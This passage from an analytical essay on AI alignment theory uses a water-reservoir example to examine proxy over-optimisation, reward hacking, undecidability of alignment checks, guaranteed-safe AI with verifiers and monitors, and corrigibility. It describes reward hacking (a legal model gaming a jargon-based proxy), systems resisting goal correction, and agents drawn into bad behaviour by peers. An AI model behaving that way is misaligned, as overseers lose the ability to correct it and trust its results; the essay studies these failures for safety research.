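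If states vary continuously, there is no safe level of accuracy of this kind. Suppose the technique guarantees that scores differ by more than α with probability less than β. Some catastrophic goal still meets the guarantee, however small α and β are, because it can match people's values almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst state. This doesn't contradict the 2ε bound, which requires every estimate to be close.

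Cross and colleagues also consider goals that include everything people care about but trade the parts off differently. When the possible outcomes are bounded, pursuing such a goal can reduce human value to η or below exactly when some efficient outcome is that bad. An outcome is efficient if getting more of one thing would require giving up some of another. In the valley, every split that uses all the water is efficient, including 12, 0, 0, which gives the farm everything and has a value of 3.46 under square roots. Maximizing a proxy that values each unit at 1.01 on the farm and 1.00 elsewhere would produce this split. That proxy includes all three uses with almost the right relative importance, but it does more damage than the proxy that left out the river, because it doesn't account for how each extra unit matters less to a use that already has plenty.

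These results show that catastrophic goals can pass, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say this too, and describe the spiked goal as unnatural. Estimating the likelihood would require assumptions about which goals training favours. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to arguments that go straight from misalignment to disaster. Some degree of misalignment would be unsurprising, but a catastrophe requires a much stronger kind.

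Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to close this gap in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by calculating how much information a safe goal must contain. They assume that the value of one outcome tells a system nothing about the value of any other. To keep average value at or above a safety threshold *V*, a highly capable system's goal must then contain at least this many bits about what people want:

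(1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/ε) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − ε))].

Here *p* is the largest chance that such a system could bring about any particular outcome, and ε is roughly the value people would get if it pursued an arbitrary goal. With *V* at 0.5, ε at 0.001 and *p* at one in a million, the answer is only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases are much harder. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

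The requirement depends heavily on the independence assumption. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by letting groups of outcomes share a value, but the groups are still independent. As with Nayebi's lower bounds, the requirement could be far smaller if simple rules capture most of what people want.

### What experiments have measured

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Since asking people is expensive, they let a large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller proxies on its choices. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded the large model's score. One method, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the "true" reward followed

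*d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. It peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model.

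Random error alone doesn't explain why true reward falls. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy. For true reward to fall, the proxy's errors must be more harmful than that, for instance because they are largest for unusual answers.

More recent work measures how much extra data helps. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest true reward each could reach before over-optimisation set in. It grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory gives a reason. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so a system can do no better than pick the best of those. If answers'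 rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and all the answers are relevant to the request, the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*M*)).

By this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Doubling the original ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons.

The formula fitted the experiments closely, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The "true" reward again came from a model, with 70 billion parameters, so the results show how one model's judgments diverge from another's. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

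Optimizing a proxy sometimes fails to raise the true reward even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, as the model learned to sound more like a lawyer without getting better at legal reasoning.

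### Limiting how hard the system optimises

If true reward rises before it falls, one remedy is to stop early. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy can contain about what people want, some proxy will improve on the starting point when optimised to the right strength, provided that some policies that look equally promising at the start are actually better than others. The theorem doesn't specify that strength.

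Cross and colleagues suggest building quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring share *q* of the plans that a trusted baseline would produce, rather than always taking the plan with the highest score. With *q* at 10%, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the baseline. If the baseline is the valley's old water managers, and they would have ruined the river in one season out of 1,000, the system will do so in at most one out of 100, however bad its goal is. This limit is guaranteed, but the risk returns every season. The drawback is that the system usually passes over the best plan and will hardly ever find one that the old managers wouldn't have thought of.

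A quantilizer's guarantee also depends on how good its baseline is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrates rare bad outputs, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 as optimization continues, so stopping early helps. True reward falls from the start if the proxy instead overrates an output that the starting model already gives half the time. A quantilizer with that model as its baseline and *q* at 50% could give that output every time.

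Penalising drift from the starting model, as RLHF does, has a similar weakness. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from using a proxy depends on the strength of the penalty and the proxy's mean squared error. But the proof assumes that the errors average to zero, so it doesn't cover a proxy that always undervalues the river.

### Keeping the system uncertain about the goal

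A system could also allow for the possibility that its goal is incomplete. Suppose it values water by logarithms and gives a probability *p* to the river mattering as much as the farm and the town. Maximising expected value, it sends the river 12*p*/(2 + *p*) units:

| Probability that the river matters | Farm, town, river | Total value if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 6, 0 | No lower limit |
| 1% | 5.97, 5.97, 0.06 | 0.76 |
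| 50% | 4.8, 4.8, 2.4 | 4.01 |

Allowing even a 1% chance that the river matters makes the loss limited instead of unbounded, but 0.06 units is too little to save many fish. At 50%, the result is close to the best possible 4.16. If the river turns out not to matter, the farm and the town have together lost 0.45 unnecessarily.

More generally, suppose all the candidate goals score plans from 0 to 1 and the system gives the true goal *V* probability *p*. Let *W* be the average of the others, *y* the plan it picks and *z* the truly best plan. Since *y* has the highest expected score,

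*V*(*z*) − *V*(*y*) ≤ ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*W*(*y*) − *W*(*z*)) ≤ (1 − *p*)/*p*.

With *p* at 0.9, the loss is at most 0.11. At 0.5 or below, the bound guarantees nothing. It also gives no protection if the true goal is missing from the list because nobody considered the fishers.

Eckersley's discussion of uncertainty implies that averaging the candidate goals produces another fixed goal, and a system can pursue that one too hard as well. Uncertainty helps more when the system treats it as a reason to ask. In the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, a robot that doesn't know what its owner wants has reason to learn from her before acting. Asking takes time and requires people who can answer correctly.

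### Correcting the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prefer a goal that people keep revising. In their extended model, people regularly check the state of the world, then replace the proxy, keep it, or switch the system off.

Revising the proxy doesn't guarantee anything by itself. In the worst case, a system destroys a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it counts, so the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to increase the counted ones. People then put into the proxy whichever attributes currently give the most value for an extra unit of resources. For small enough changes, any gain in this proxy is a real gain for people.

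Suppose the farm and the town each have 2 units of water, the river has 8, and the value of each share is its square root. An extra unit is then worth about 0.35 to the farm or the town and 0.18 to the river. The proxy should therefore count the farm and the town, and moving water to them helps until all three have 4 units, when people have to stop the system. If it moves one unit a day out of the river and people review it weekly, it reaches the best split on the fourth day and leaves the river with one unit by the seventh. The guarantee therefore limits how fast the system may change the world relative to how fast people can react.

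A different safeguard is to forbid any change to omitted attributes. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any increase in it is then a real improvement. In this example, though, the rule would achieve nothing, because the river would keep its 8 units and the farm and the town already share the other 4 equally. Combining the two safeguards works better. If people repeatedly let the system trade between the attributes with the most and the least to gain, while everything else stays fixed, the process converges to the best outcome. But people must know how much each attribute currently matters, and the system must be able to leave a presumably long and partly unknown list of things unchanged.

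Researchers have also tried repairing learned rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that, under its assumptions, guarantees results no worse than a reference policy's, but not much better. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

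All these corrections work only if the system lets people make them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell include this as a condition because a system that scores well by draining the river would also score well by keeping the proxy that rewards draining it.

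## Whether a system can be proved aligned

The farming company wants to know whether its system accepts correction before handing over the gates. A theorem from 1953 rules out any checker that can take the code of any AI system and correctly answer whether the system will behave as its specification requires. Several recent papers conclude that nobody can guarantee alignment, but the theorem is about checkers that must work for every possible program, and the company needs to check only one.

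### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites a computation that found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

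In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every program and every input. The question is known as the halting problem, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose a program H could do it. Given the code of any program and an input, H always finishes and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the code of a program *p*, D uses H to find out what *p* does when its input is its own code. If the answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops.
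3. Now run D on its own code. If H answers "stops", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
4. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H can't exist.

If H is a real program that always gives some answer, anyone can run it on D and see that D does the opposite of that answer. A different checker might be right about D, but it would give a wrong answer or never finish on some other program.

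### From halting to alignment

Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for each input, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is under 100 lines long.

To see why alignment is such a property, suppose a checker correctly classified every reservoir program as aligned or misaligned. Anyone could then use it to find out whether a program *p* stops on an input *x*.

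In the first case, the specification only forbids emptying the reservoir, so a system that leaves the gates shut satisfies it. We can write a reservoir program that keeps the gates shut while it runs a program *p* on an input *x*, and empties the reservoir if *p* ever stops. The reservoir program is aligned exactly when *p* runs forever on *x*.

Suppose the specification also requires the town to get its water, so doing nothing violates it. A new program could first run *p* on *x* and, if *p* stops, run the gates exactly as some aligned program would. The new program is aligned exactly when *p* stops.

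Under either specification, the checker's verdict would settle whether *p* stops. Since no algorithm can do that for every *p*, the checker can't exist.

Requiring prompt decisions doesn't avoid the problem. A program could set the gates perfectly each week, run *p* for one more step, and drain the reservoir if *p* has stopped. Each weekly decision takes limited time, but whether the system stays aligned forever still depends on whether *p* ever stops. For a single 26-week season, one can find out by running *p* for 26 steps.

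### How far the published versions go

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues published a version of this argument in 2021 as *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. According to *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), the 2021 paper covered whether an AI system would harm humans and whether people could contain it. Großmann describes the result as a limit on monitoring, because no general procedure can decide, while a sufficiently expressive system is running, whether an action will cause harm.

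Melo and colleagues start from a more favourable assumption, that people have already turned their values into a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. Even so, no verifier can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. Their informal proof resembles Turing's. In it, an AI model contains the verifier and a copy of its own code, runs the verifier on itself, and then does the opposite of what the verifier concluded.

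Melo and colleagues see the theorem as a reason to design systems for proof from the start, since no method of proof will work on every trained system. They don't conclude that alignment is impossible, because some systems are provably aligned and engineers can combine proven parts into larger systems using operations that preserve the proof.

According to *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), checking alignment over all inputs is undecidable for Turing-complete systems, which can run any program if they have enough memory. For feedforward networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of steps, it is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case. Agarwal also argues that a finite number of observations can't generally certify a system over an unlimited range of inputs. If the reservoir system has passed 10,000 tests, there is always another program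 that would have passed the same tests and would drain the reservoir on the next gauge reading. Despite its title, the paper limits its claim to "open-ended or unbounded input domains" and describes which guarantees remain achievable.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) takes the term "unverifiability" from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and extends the impossibility to finite hardware, systems that rewrite themselves, and AI systems that supervise one another. It argues that no verifier can be sound (never approving a bad system), complete (approving every good system) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time) at once.

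### One program, and a checker that may refuse

The proof that the filter on the gates protects the town's water doesn't conflict with any of this, because it is about one program, and undecidability doesn't apply to a single program. The program is either aligned or not, so if one checker always prints "aligned" and another always prints "misaligned", one of them is correct about it. The difficulty is knowing which, and we can determine that with a proof.

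A checker can also be useful without being complete. Suppose it spends an hour looking for a proof that a program meets its specification, approves the program if it finds one, and rejects it otherwise. It always finishes, and if its proof rules are sound, it never approves a misaligned program. It only errs by rejecting good programs whose proofs take too long to find or don't exist. The company might lose a few excellent reservoir programs this way, which is acceptable because it needs only one program.

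This answer helps less with the systems people most want to use. A checker that rejects every system is sound, because it never approves a bad one, but it is useless. There appears to be no proof that a large language model will behave as intended in every conversation, and defenders of the impossibility results can fairly point out that we can't yet verify most of the systems we want. But Rice's theorem doesn't show that this must continue, since the theorem would still hold if engineers learned to build a chatbot along with a proof that it behaves as intended.

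### Safe programs that have no proof

Sometimes the checker would fail even with unlimited time. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic, and a computer can list the axioms, then some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from them. A similar result follows from the halting problem. Suppose the axioms prove only true statements, including every true statement of the form "program *p* runs forever on input *x*". Then anyone could solve the halting problem by running *p* on *x* while going through every possible proof, shortest first. Eventually either *p* would stop or a proof that it runs forever would turn up. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, some programs must run forever without the axioms proving that they do.

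Gödel also showed that such axioms can't prove their own consistency. So we can write a reservoir program that is safe but can't be proved safe from the axioms. Each week it sets the gates correctly, then examines another million proofs from the axioms, and it drains the reservoir if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, it will never find one. But proving the program safe would also prove the axioms consistent, which can't be done from the axioms themselves.

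Gumbau Mezquita concludes from Gödel's theorem that a verifier working within fixed axioms will either fail to certify some safe systems or certify some unsafe ones. That is correct, but a safe system remains safe without a certificate. In this example, the engineer can also delete the search for contradictions. The shorter program sets the gates in exactly the same way and may be easy to prove safe.

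### The claim that misalignment is inevitable

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, draw a much stronger conclusion from Gödel and Turing. Their paper appeared in April 2026 in the peer-reviewed journal PNAS Nexus, with Hector Zenil of King's College London as senior author. It claims a mathematical proof that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. An earlier and longer preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), sets out the reasoning:

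1. General intelligence requires a system that can carry out any computation. Weaker formal systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, are predictable but not expressive enough.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there are true statements that the system's framework can't prove. When it meets one, it has to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, and the results may be unpredictable.
3. Any rules added to constrain the system create a larger framework, which is incomplete too. No finite stack of controls makes the system fully predictable.
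4. By Turing's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every agent whether its outputs will settle down. One can build an agent that runs a program *p*, keeps changing its outputs while *p* is running, and gives a constant output once *p* stops. Its outputs settle exactly if *p* stops.
5. Perfect alignment is therefore unattainable, and people should manage misalignment instead of trying to eliminate it.

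The conclusion doesn't follow, because an unpredictable system can still be aligned. Programmers can prove that a chess engine makes only legal moves, even though they can't predict which moves it will make. The reservoir system may never need to settle an unprovable statement of arithmetic to divide 100 units of water. If it did, it could guess and still keep supplying the town.

A system could settle into a stable pattern without being aligned, such as draining the river every summer, and an aligned system could alternate forever between two equally good schedules. The preprint also extends its conclusion from the specially built agents in its proof to "any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent based on a large language model. This is again a step from a result about all programs to a claim about one program.

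A more basic difficulty is that Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. If every sufficiently general system were misaligned, a checker for those systems would be easy to write, because it could answer "misaligned" every time. The undecidability of alignment therefore requires that some of these systems are aligned, so it can't be what makes misalignment inevitable.

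*Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), King's College London's announcement of the paper, describes "perfect guaranteed alignment" as impossible. The word "guaranteed" makes the claim more defensible, but it would still need to be limited to general-purpose methods or to systems that weren't designed to be proved aligned.

### Letting diverse systems check one another

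Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose "agentic neurodivergence", in which developers would deliberately create agents with different objectives, such as maximising welfare, following moral rules, seeking truth or exploring new ideas. These agents would compete and cooperate so that none could dominate. No central controller would oversee them, since it would be one more agent that nobody could fully control.

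The preprint argues that if the agents' objectives differ enough, the probability that all of them become harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of five independent agents has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is 41%, and one may be enough to cause harm if it controls the gates.

It is also doubtful that the models are independent. The preprint suggests that shared biases in training data may explain why its models gave similar answers. If there is a 1% chance of a flaw that affects every model, the risk that they all fail together can't fall below 1%, however many models there are. Agents can also draw one another into bad behaviour, as when the agent in the attack on Hugging Face noted that its peers were doing it. Großmann cites a study of opinion dynamics in which pressure to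 conform could push a population of agents to the opposite of each agent's default position.

To test their idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had models debate ten ethical questions, including whether people should have a right to medically assisted euthanasia in any circumstance of suffering and whether to restrict free speech to combat misinformation. In one set-up, commercial models such as ChatGPT and Grok debated with a human expert in AI ethics who tried to provoke them. In the other, open models debated with one another, and the researchers prompted two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to take contrarian or extreme positions. The researchers call these provocateurs "red agents". Participants took turns, and a debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row, or 45 minutes. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments.

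The researchers used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped similar comments. According to the preprint, the commercial debates peaked at 5 groups of opinions, while the open ones reached more than 12. The researchers also calculated an "opinion stability index" from changes in a comment's meaning, complexity and emotional tone, weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and counted a change of opinion when a model's index fell below a threshold. Open models changed their opinions much more often, and the scoring attributed most of the changes to the red agents. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the variety among open models makes a community of agents more resilient.

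The comparison changes several things at once. One human provoked the commercial models, while two AI models provoked the open ones. The preprint acknowledges that this probably contributed to the difference. It also names at least 11 open models but only about six commercial ones, and more participants would probably produce more opinion groups. The "proprietary" group included Meta's LLaMA, whose weights anyone can download.

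One of the two tests for influence was easy to pass. It averages how close a comment is to a red agent's comment in time and in meaning, and an average above 0.6 is enough to credit the red agent with a change of opinion. In a 50-comment debate, a comment posted right after one by a red agent scores about 0.8 for time, so it needs only a little over 0.4 for meaning. Two comments on the same question might well reach that without either having influenced the other.

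Even with better measurements, a wide range of opinions isn't the same as safety. The agents in the reported debates had nothing to damage and never had to stop another agent from doing harm. More varied opinions might help a group notice a bad plan, but they might also produce one. By the preprint's own classification, the red agents made more comments that favoured harming humans. King's College London reports that the commercial models' rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already off course, but the preprint presents this only as a possibility. A more relevant experiment would give several systems joint control of a town's simulated reservoir, make one of them try to drain it, and measure how much water the town received.

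The experiments don't bear on the theorem. Turing's proof concerns all possible programs, so finding that these models always or never agree would neither refute nor confirm it. The theorem also doesn't favour the proposal over central control, because a group of interacting programs is itself a program, and Rice's theorem applies to it as much as to a single agent.

### Finite machines

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *M* bits of memory and no outside input can be in at most 2ᴹ different states. If it is still running after 2ᴹ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. One can therefore decide whether it stops by running it and counting the steps.

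Melo and colleagues reply that checking any computer would take a much bigger one, which would itself need checking. But the main obstacle is time, since a step counter adds only about *M* bits of memory. At a billion billion steps a second, 2⁸⁰ steps take two weeks, which is roughly the limit of what Melo and colleagues consider practical. With 100 bits of memory, the count could take 40,000 years, and an ordinary laptop has billions of bits.

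Neural networks have a similar problem, even though a feedforward network always finishes. Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are warning lights, each 1 when on and 0 when off. A single ReLU unit is enough to calculate

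1 − max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*).

This equals 0 if *c* is on while *a* and *b* are off, and 1 otherwise, so it represents the condition "*a* is on, or *b* is on, or *c* is off". A network can add up hundreds of such conditions on 100 lights and open the gate fully only if all of them are true. Checking whether the gate can ever open fully then means checking whether some combination of lights satisfies every condition. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and nobody knows a method that solves all such puzzles quickly.

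Transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, can be even harder to check. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues showing that, for an idealised type of transformer, checking simple properties can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Melo and colleagues point out that although a chatbot's network takes a limited number of steps to produce each word, an agent that calls it repeatedly may never stop. Developers usually limit the number of calls.

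These are worst cases, and engineers often do well in spite of them. Checking a finite system against rules about what must happen over time is also intractable in the worst case, but chip designers have relied on such checks for decades. They succeed partly because they build chips that are easy to check. The reservoir's engineers could likewise avoid building a network full of interlocking conditions, or they could leave the network unchecked and put the filter after it.

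Gumbau Mezquita has another reply to the argument from finite machines. A system that keeps changing may run on any of infinitely many finite configurations, so a guarantee has to cover them all. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. So although engineers can exhaustively check one network of reservoirs, no algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether it holds in networks of every finite size. As with Rice's theorem, the difficulty lies in covering every specification. A single argument can prove that a particular specification holds in infinitely many cases. The proof for the town's filter, for example, works for a season of any length because it shows that each week leaves enough water for the weeks after it.

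### Open-ended settings

Defenders of the impossibility results can reply that a reservoir is too easy an example. Großmann's claim is about systems in an open and changing world, where whether an action is harmful may depend on facts nobody has yet. He imagines an AI system helping a drug company improve how two proteins bind. This seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that depends on a closely related interaction. The same knowledge then becomes dangerous, which no analysis of the system's code would have revealed.

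This serious limit on guarantees comes from missing facts about the world and has little to do with Turing's result. It would remain even if a perfect checker for programs existed. Engineers can reduce the problem by proving something narrower, such as "never releases more than 100 units" instead of "never causes harm", but the narrower property may leave out some of what people care about.

In some settings, even a narrow property is difficult to enforce. The town's filter works because a dangerous gate setting is visible as a number, but harmful requests to a chatbot have no such mark. Großmann cites work by Ball and colleagues (2026), who construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also identify settings in which filtering the model's outputs is computationally intractable. A company that can't check its chatbot's code therefore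 can't assume a simple filter will give it the assurance the town has.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A safety proof for one version of a program may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns each version's code into the next version's, while the definition of safety stays fixed. He proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether an update preserves its safety status, meaning that both versions are safe or both are unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

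He concludes from this that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a system will be safe, even if people know the current one is. The exception is a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, which by his definition is no longer general.

His own example contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update produces a program that answers only the input 0, so every safe program becomes unsafe. Once we know that the current version is safe, we can tell without examining the code that the update will make it unsafe. Whether the update preserves safety was undecidable only because the theorem didn't assume we knew whether the current version was safe.

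Other update rules do support his conclusion. Suppose each new version's setting for week 1 is whatever the old version would have chosen for week 2, and safety concerns only week 1. Knowing that the current version is safe in week 1 doesn't help, because no algorithm can decide for every program what it will do in week 2. Whether safety after an update is decidable therefore depends on the update rule, which the owners may be able to choose. If updates can replace the system's weather forecasting but never change the filter on the gates, the town keeps its water through every version.

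Gumbau Mezquita could answer that a system with a part it can't change isn't fully general in his sense. But then his result is nearly true by definition, because nobody can guarantee what a system will become if it can turn itself into anything. The practical question is how much freedom a useful system needs, and whether a very capable one would stay within the restriction or find a way around the filter.

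He also argues that using a second AI system to supervise the first only moves the problem, because a supervisor able to audit everything a general system might do would have to be general too, and would need its own supervisor. This is right if the supervisor has to work out for itself what each new version will do, but the system could instead be required to supply a proof of safety with every update. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a short, fixed program can check one by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. Rejecting every update that lacks a proof would mean losing some good updates, and might mean losing nearly all of them if the system were anything like today's chatbots.

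## Guarantees that hold under stated assumptions

The farming company could seek a guarantee for the one system it plans to use, of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The AI's inner workings can be as hard to understand as any chatbot's, because its proposals take effect only if the verifier approves them.

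### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Suppose the specification is that the town receives at least its minimum of 10 units of water in each of the 26 weeks. Whether a gate setting meets this requirement depends on what happens to the water afterwards, which the world model describes. The original proof for the town's filter assumed that nothing evaporates and that the gauge is exact. A more careful model might include evaporation of 0 to 5 units each week and gauge errors of up to 20 units in either direction.

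This model gives a range for how much water will evaporate instead of predicting an exact amount. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, calls such a model a sound overapproximation because the real outcome always lies within that range. The model can be imprecise as long as this holds.

The verifier must show that the system meets the specification in every case the model allows. Suppose *k* weeks are left, counting the current one. The filter now permits a release to the canal or the river only if, after the town has taken its 10 units and 5 have evaporated, the gauge would still read at least

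15(*k* − 1) + 20.

The true level is then at least 15(*k* − 1), which covers the town's supply and the worst evaporation in every later week. If the filter blocks all other releases, the level falls by at most 15 a week, so the reserve still lasts. With ten weeks left, this more cautious filter holds back 155 units of water, compared with 90 for the original.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to a proof short enough for people to read. Proven limits on the probability of failure rank just below such a proof. The highest grade of specification would encode everything people might want in every context. The town's minimum is several grades lower, with other handwritten rules for limited properties.

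### When the model may be wrong

Suppose the verifier proves that, if the model is right, the chance of the town running short is at most one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case anything might happen. The overall chance of failure is then at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001,

or about one in a hundred. A proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change this figure, but halving the doubt about the model would nearly halve it. The company should therefore spend its next dollar on a better gauge or a survey of the dam, not on a better proof. Engineers also have to estimate the 1% from experience, and no theorem can tell them whether they have estimated it correctly.

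The figure is pessimistic, since many errors in the model would not harm the town. If only one wrong model in ten left the town short, the risk would be about 0.1%.

The guarantee weakens over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1% a week, this lower bound falls to 77% over the 26-week season. To raise it to 99%, the weekly chance of error would have to be at most about 1 in 2,600.

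They suggest approving a system for a short period and verifying it again before it continues. They would also monitor the real world for signs that the model is wrong and have a simpler backup system ready to take over. If the reservoir lost 12 units to evaporation in a week, the monitor could shut the canal and the river gate while some reserve remained. Engineers would then need to prove only that the backup can always make the situation safe, not that every future decision by the AI will be good. But the backup has limits too, since shutting the gates won't repair a crack in the dam.

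Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of systems above some level of risk to present a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use. They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade, though nobody had proved that a bridge couldn't fall. A safety case for the reservoir would establish its conclusion only if its premises were true, but it would list them, so the town could hire its own engineer to challenge the figure for evaporation.

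### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues propose a narrower guarantee. Since Rice's theorem rules out a general checker for arbitrary programs, they would build AI systems that always finish within a fixed number of steps. A second program, the judge, can then inspect each answer before it takes effect and replace any unacceptable one with a safe default. For the reservoir, the default might be to give the town its 10 units and keep the other gates shut. Every output of the combined system then passes the judge's check, however bad the AI is.

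This works only if the judge also finishes, an acceptable default always exists, and the judge is right about what is acceptable. Stopping doesn't make a system aligned. Melo and colleagues point out that one could use the same construction to build a system that provably misbehaves.

Loops can break the guarantee because an agent that keeps calling a language model may never stop, and a judge that approves each answer separately may miss a series of small cuts that together kill the fish. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. There would be perhaps 32 possible final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. This suits a system that writes reports, but a reservoir's gates stay in some position after its program stops, and the final state that protects the town would kill the fish.

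### Systems that accept correction

A company that can't prove its AI system will always choose well might settle for proof that it can switch the system off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Under the usual definition, from Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, a corrigible system shuts down when people press its shutdown button, doesn't press the button itself or stop people from pressing it, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its job.

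Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds on his argument that people should agree on a short list of objectives. In his model, the assistant can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. It receives five scores:

1. *Deference:* +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access:* a penalty for changing whether the off switch works.
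3. *Truthfulness:* +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact:* a penalty of up to 1 for changing what can still be achieved afterwards.
5. *Usefulness:* how well the task goes, here from −1 to 1.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these scores. Suppose the weights are 160, 102, 101, 100 and 1. Waiting instead of acting raises the first score by 2, which adds 320 to the sum. Losses on truthfulness, impact and usefulness can subtract at most 202 + 100 + 2 = 304, so the assistant always waits. Nayebi proves that any weights with large enough gaps between them produce a corrigible assistant in this one-round game. The weighted sum is still a single number, although he contrasts the design with a single reward. The design works because obedience outweighs everything else in that sum.

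Real systems would have to learn the five scores, and would learn them imperfectly. With these weights, and if the smallest side effect that matters scores −0.1, Nayebi's formula puts the chance of a violation at no more than about

0.2 × (planning error + 4 × error in the total score).

If each learned score can be off by 0.001, the total can be off by 0.464, and the limit is about 37% even with perfect planning. If the errors are ten times smaller, the limit falls below 4%. The paper's abstract describes the errors as averages, but the theorem requires a cap on the largest error in any situation, which is much harder to establish.

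Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but the conditions become very restrictive. The safety margin for low impact must exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅) × γ/(1 − γ),

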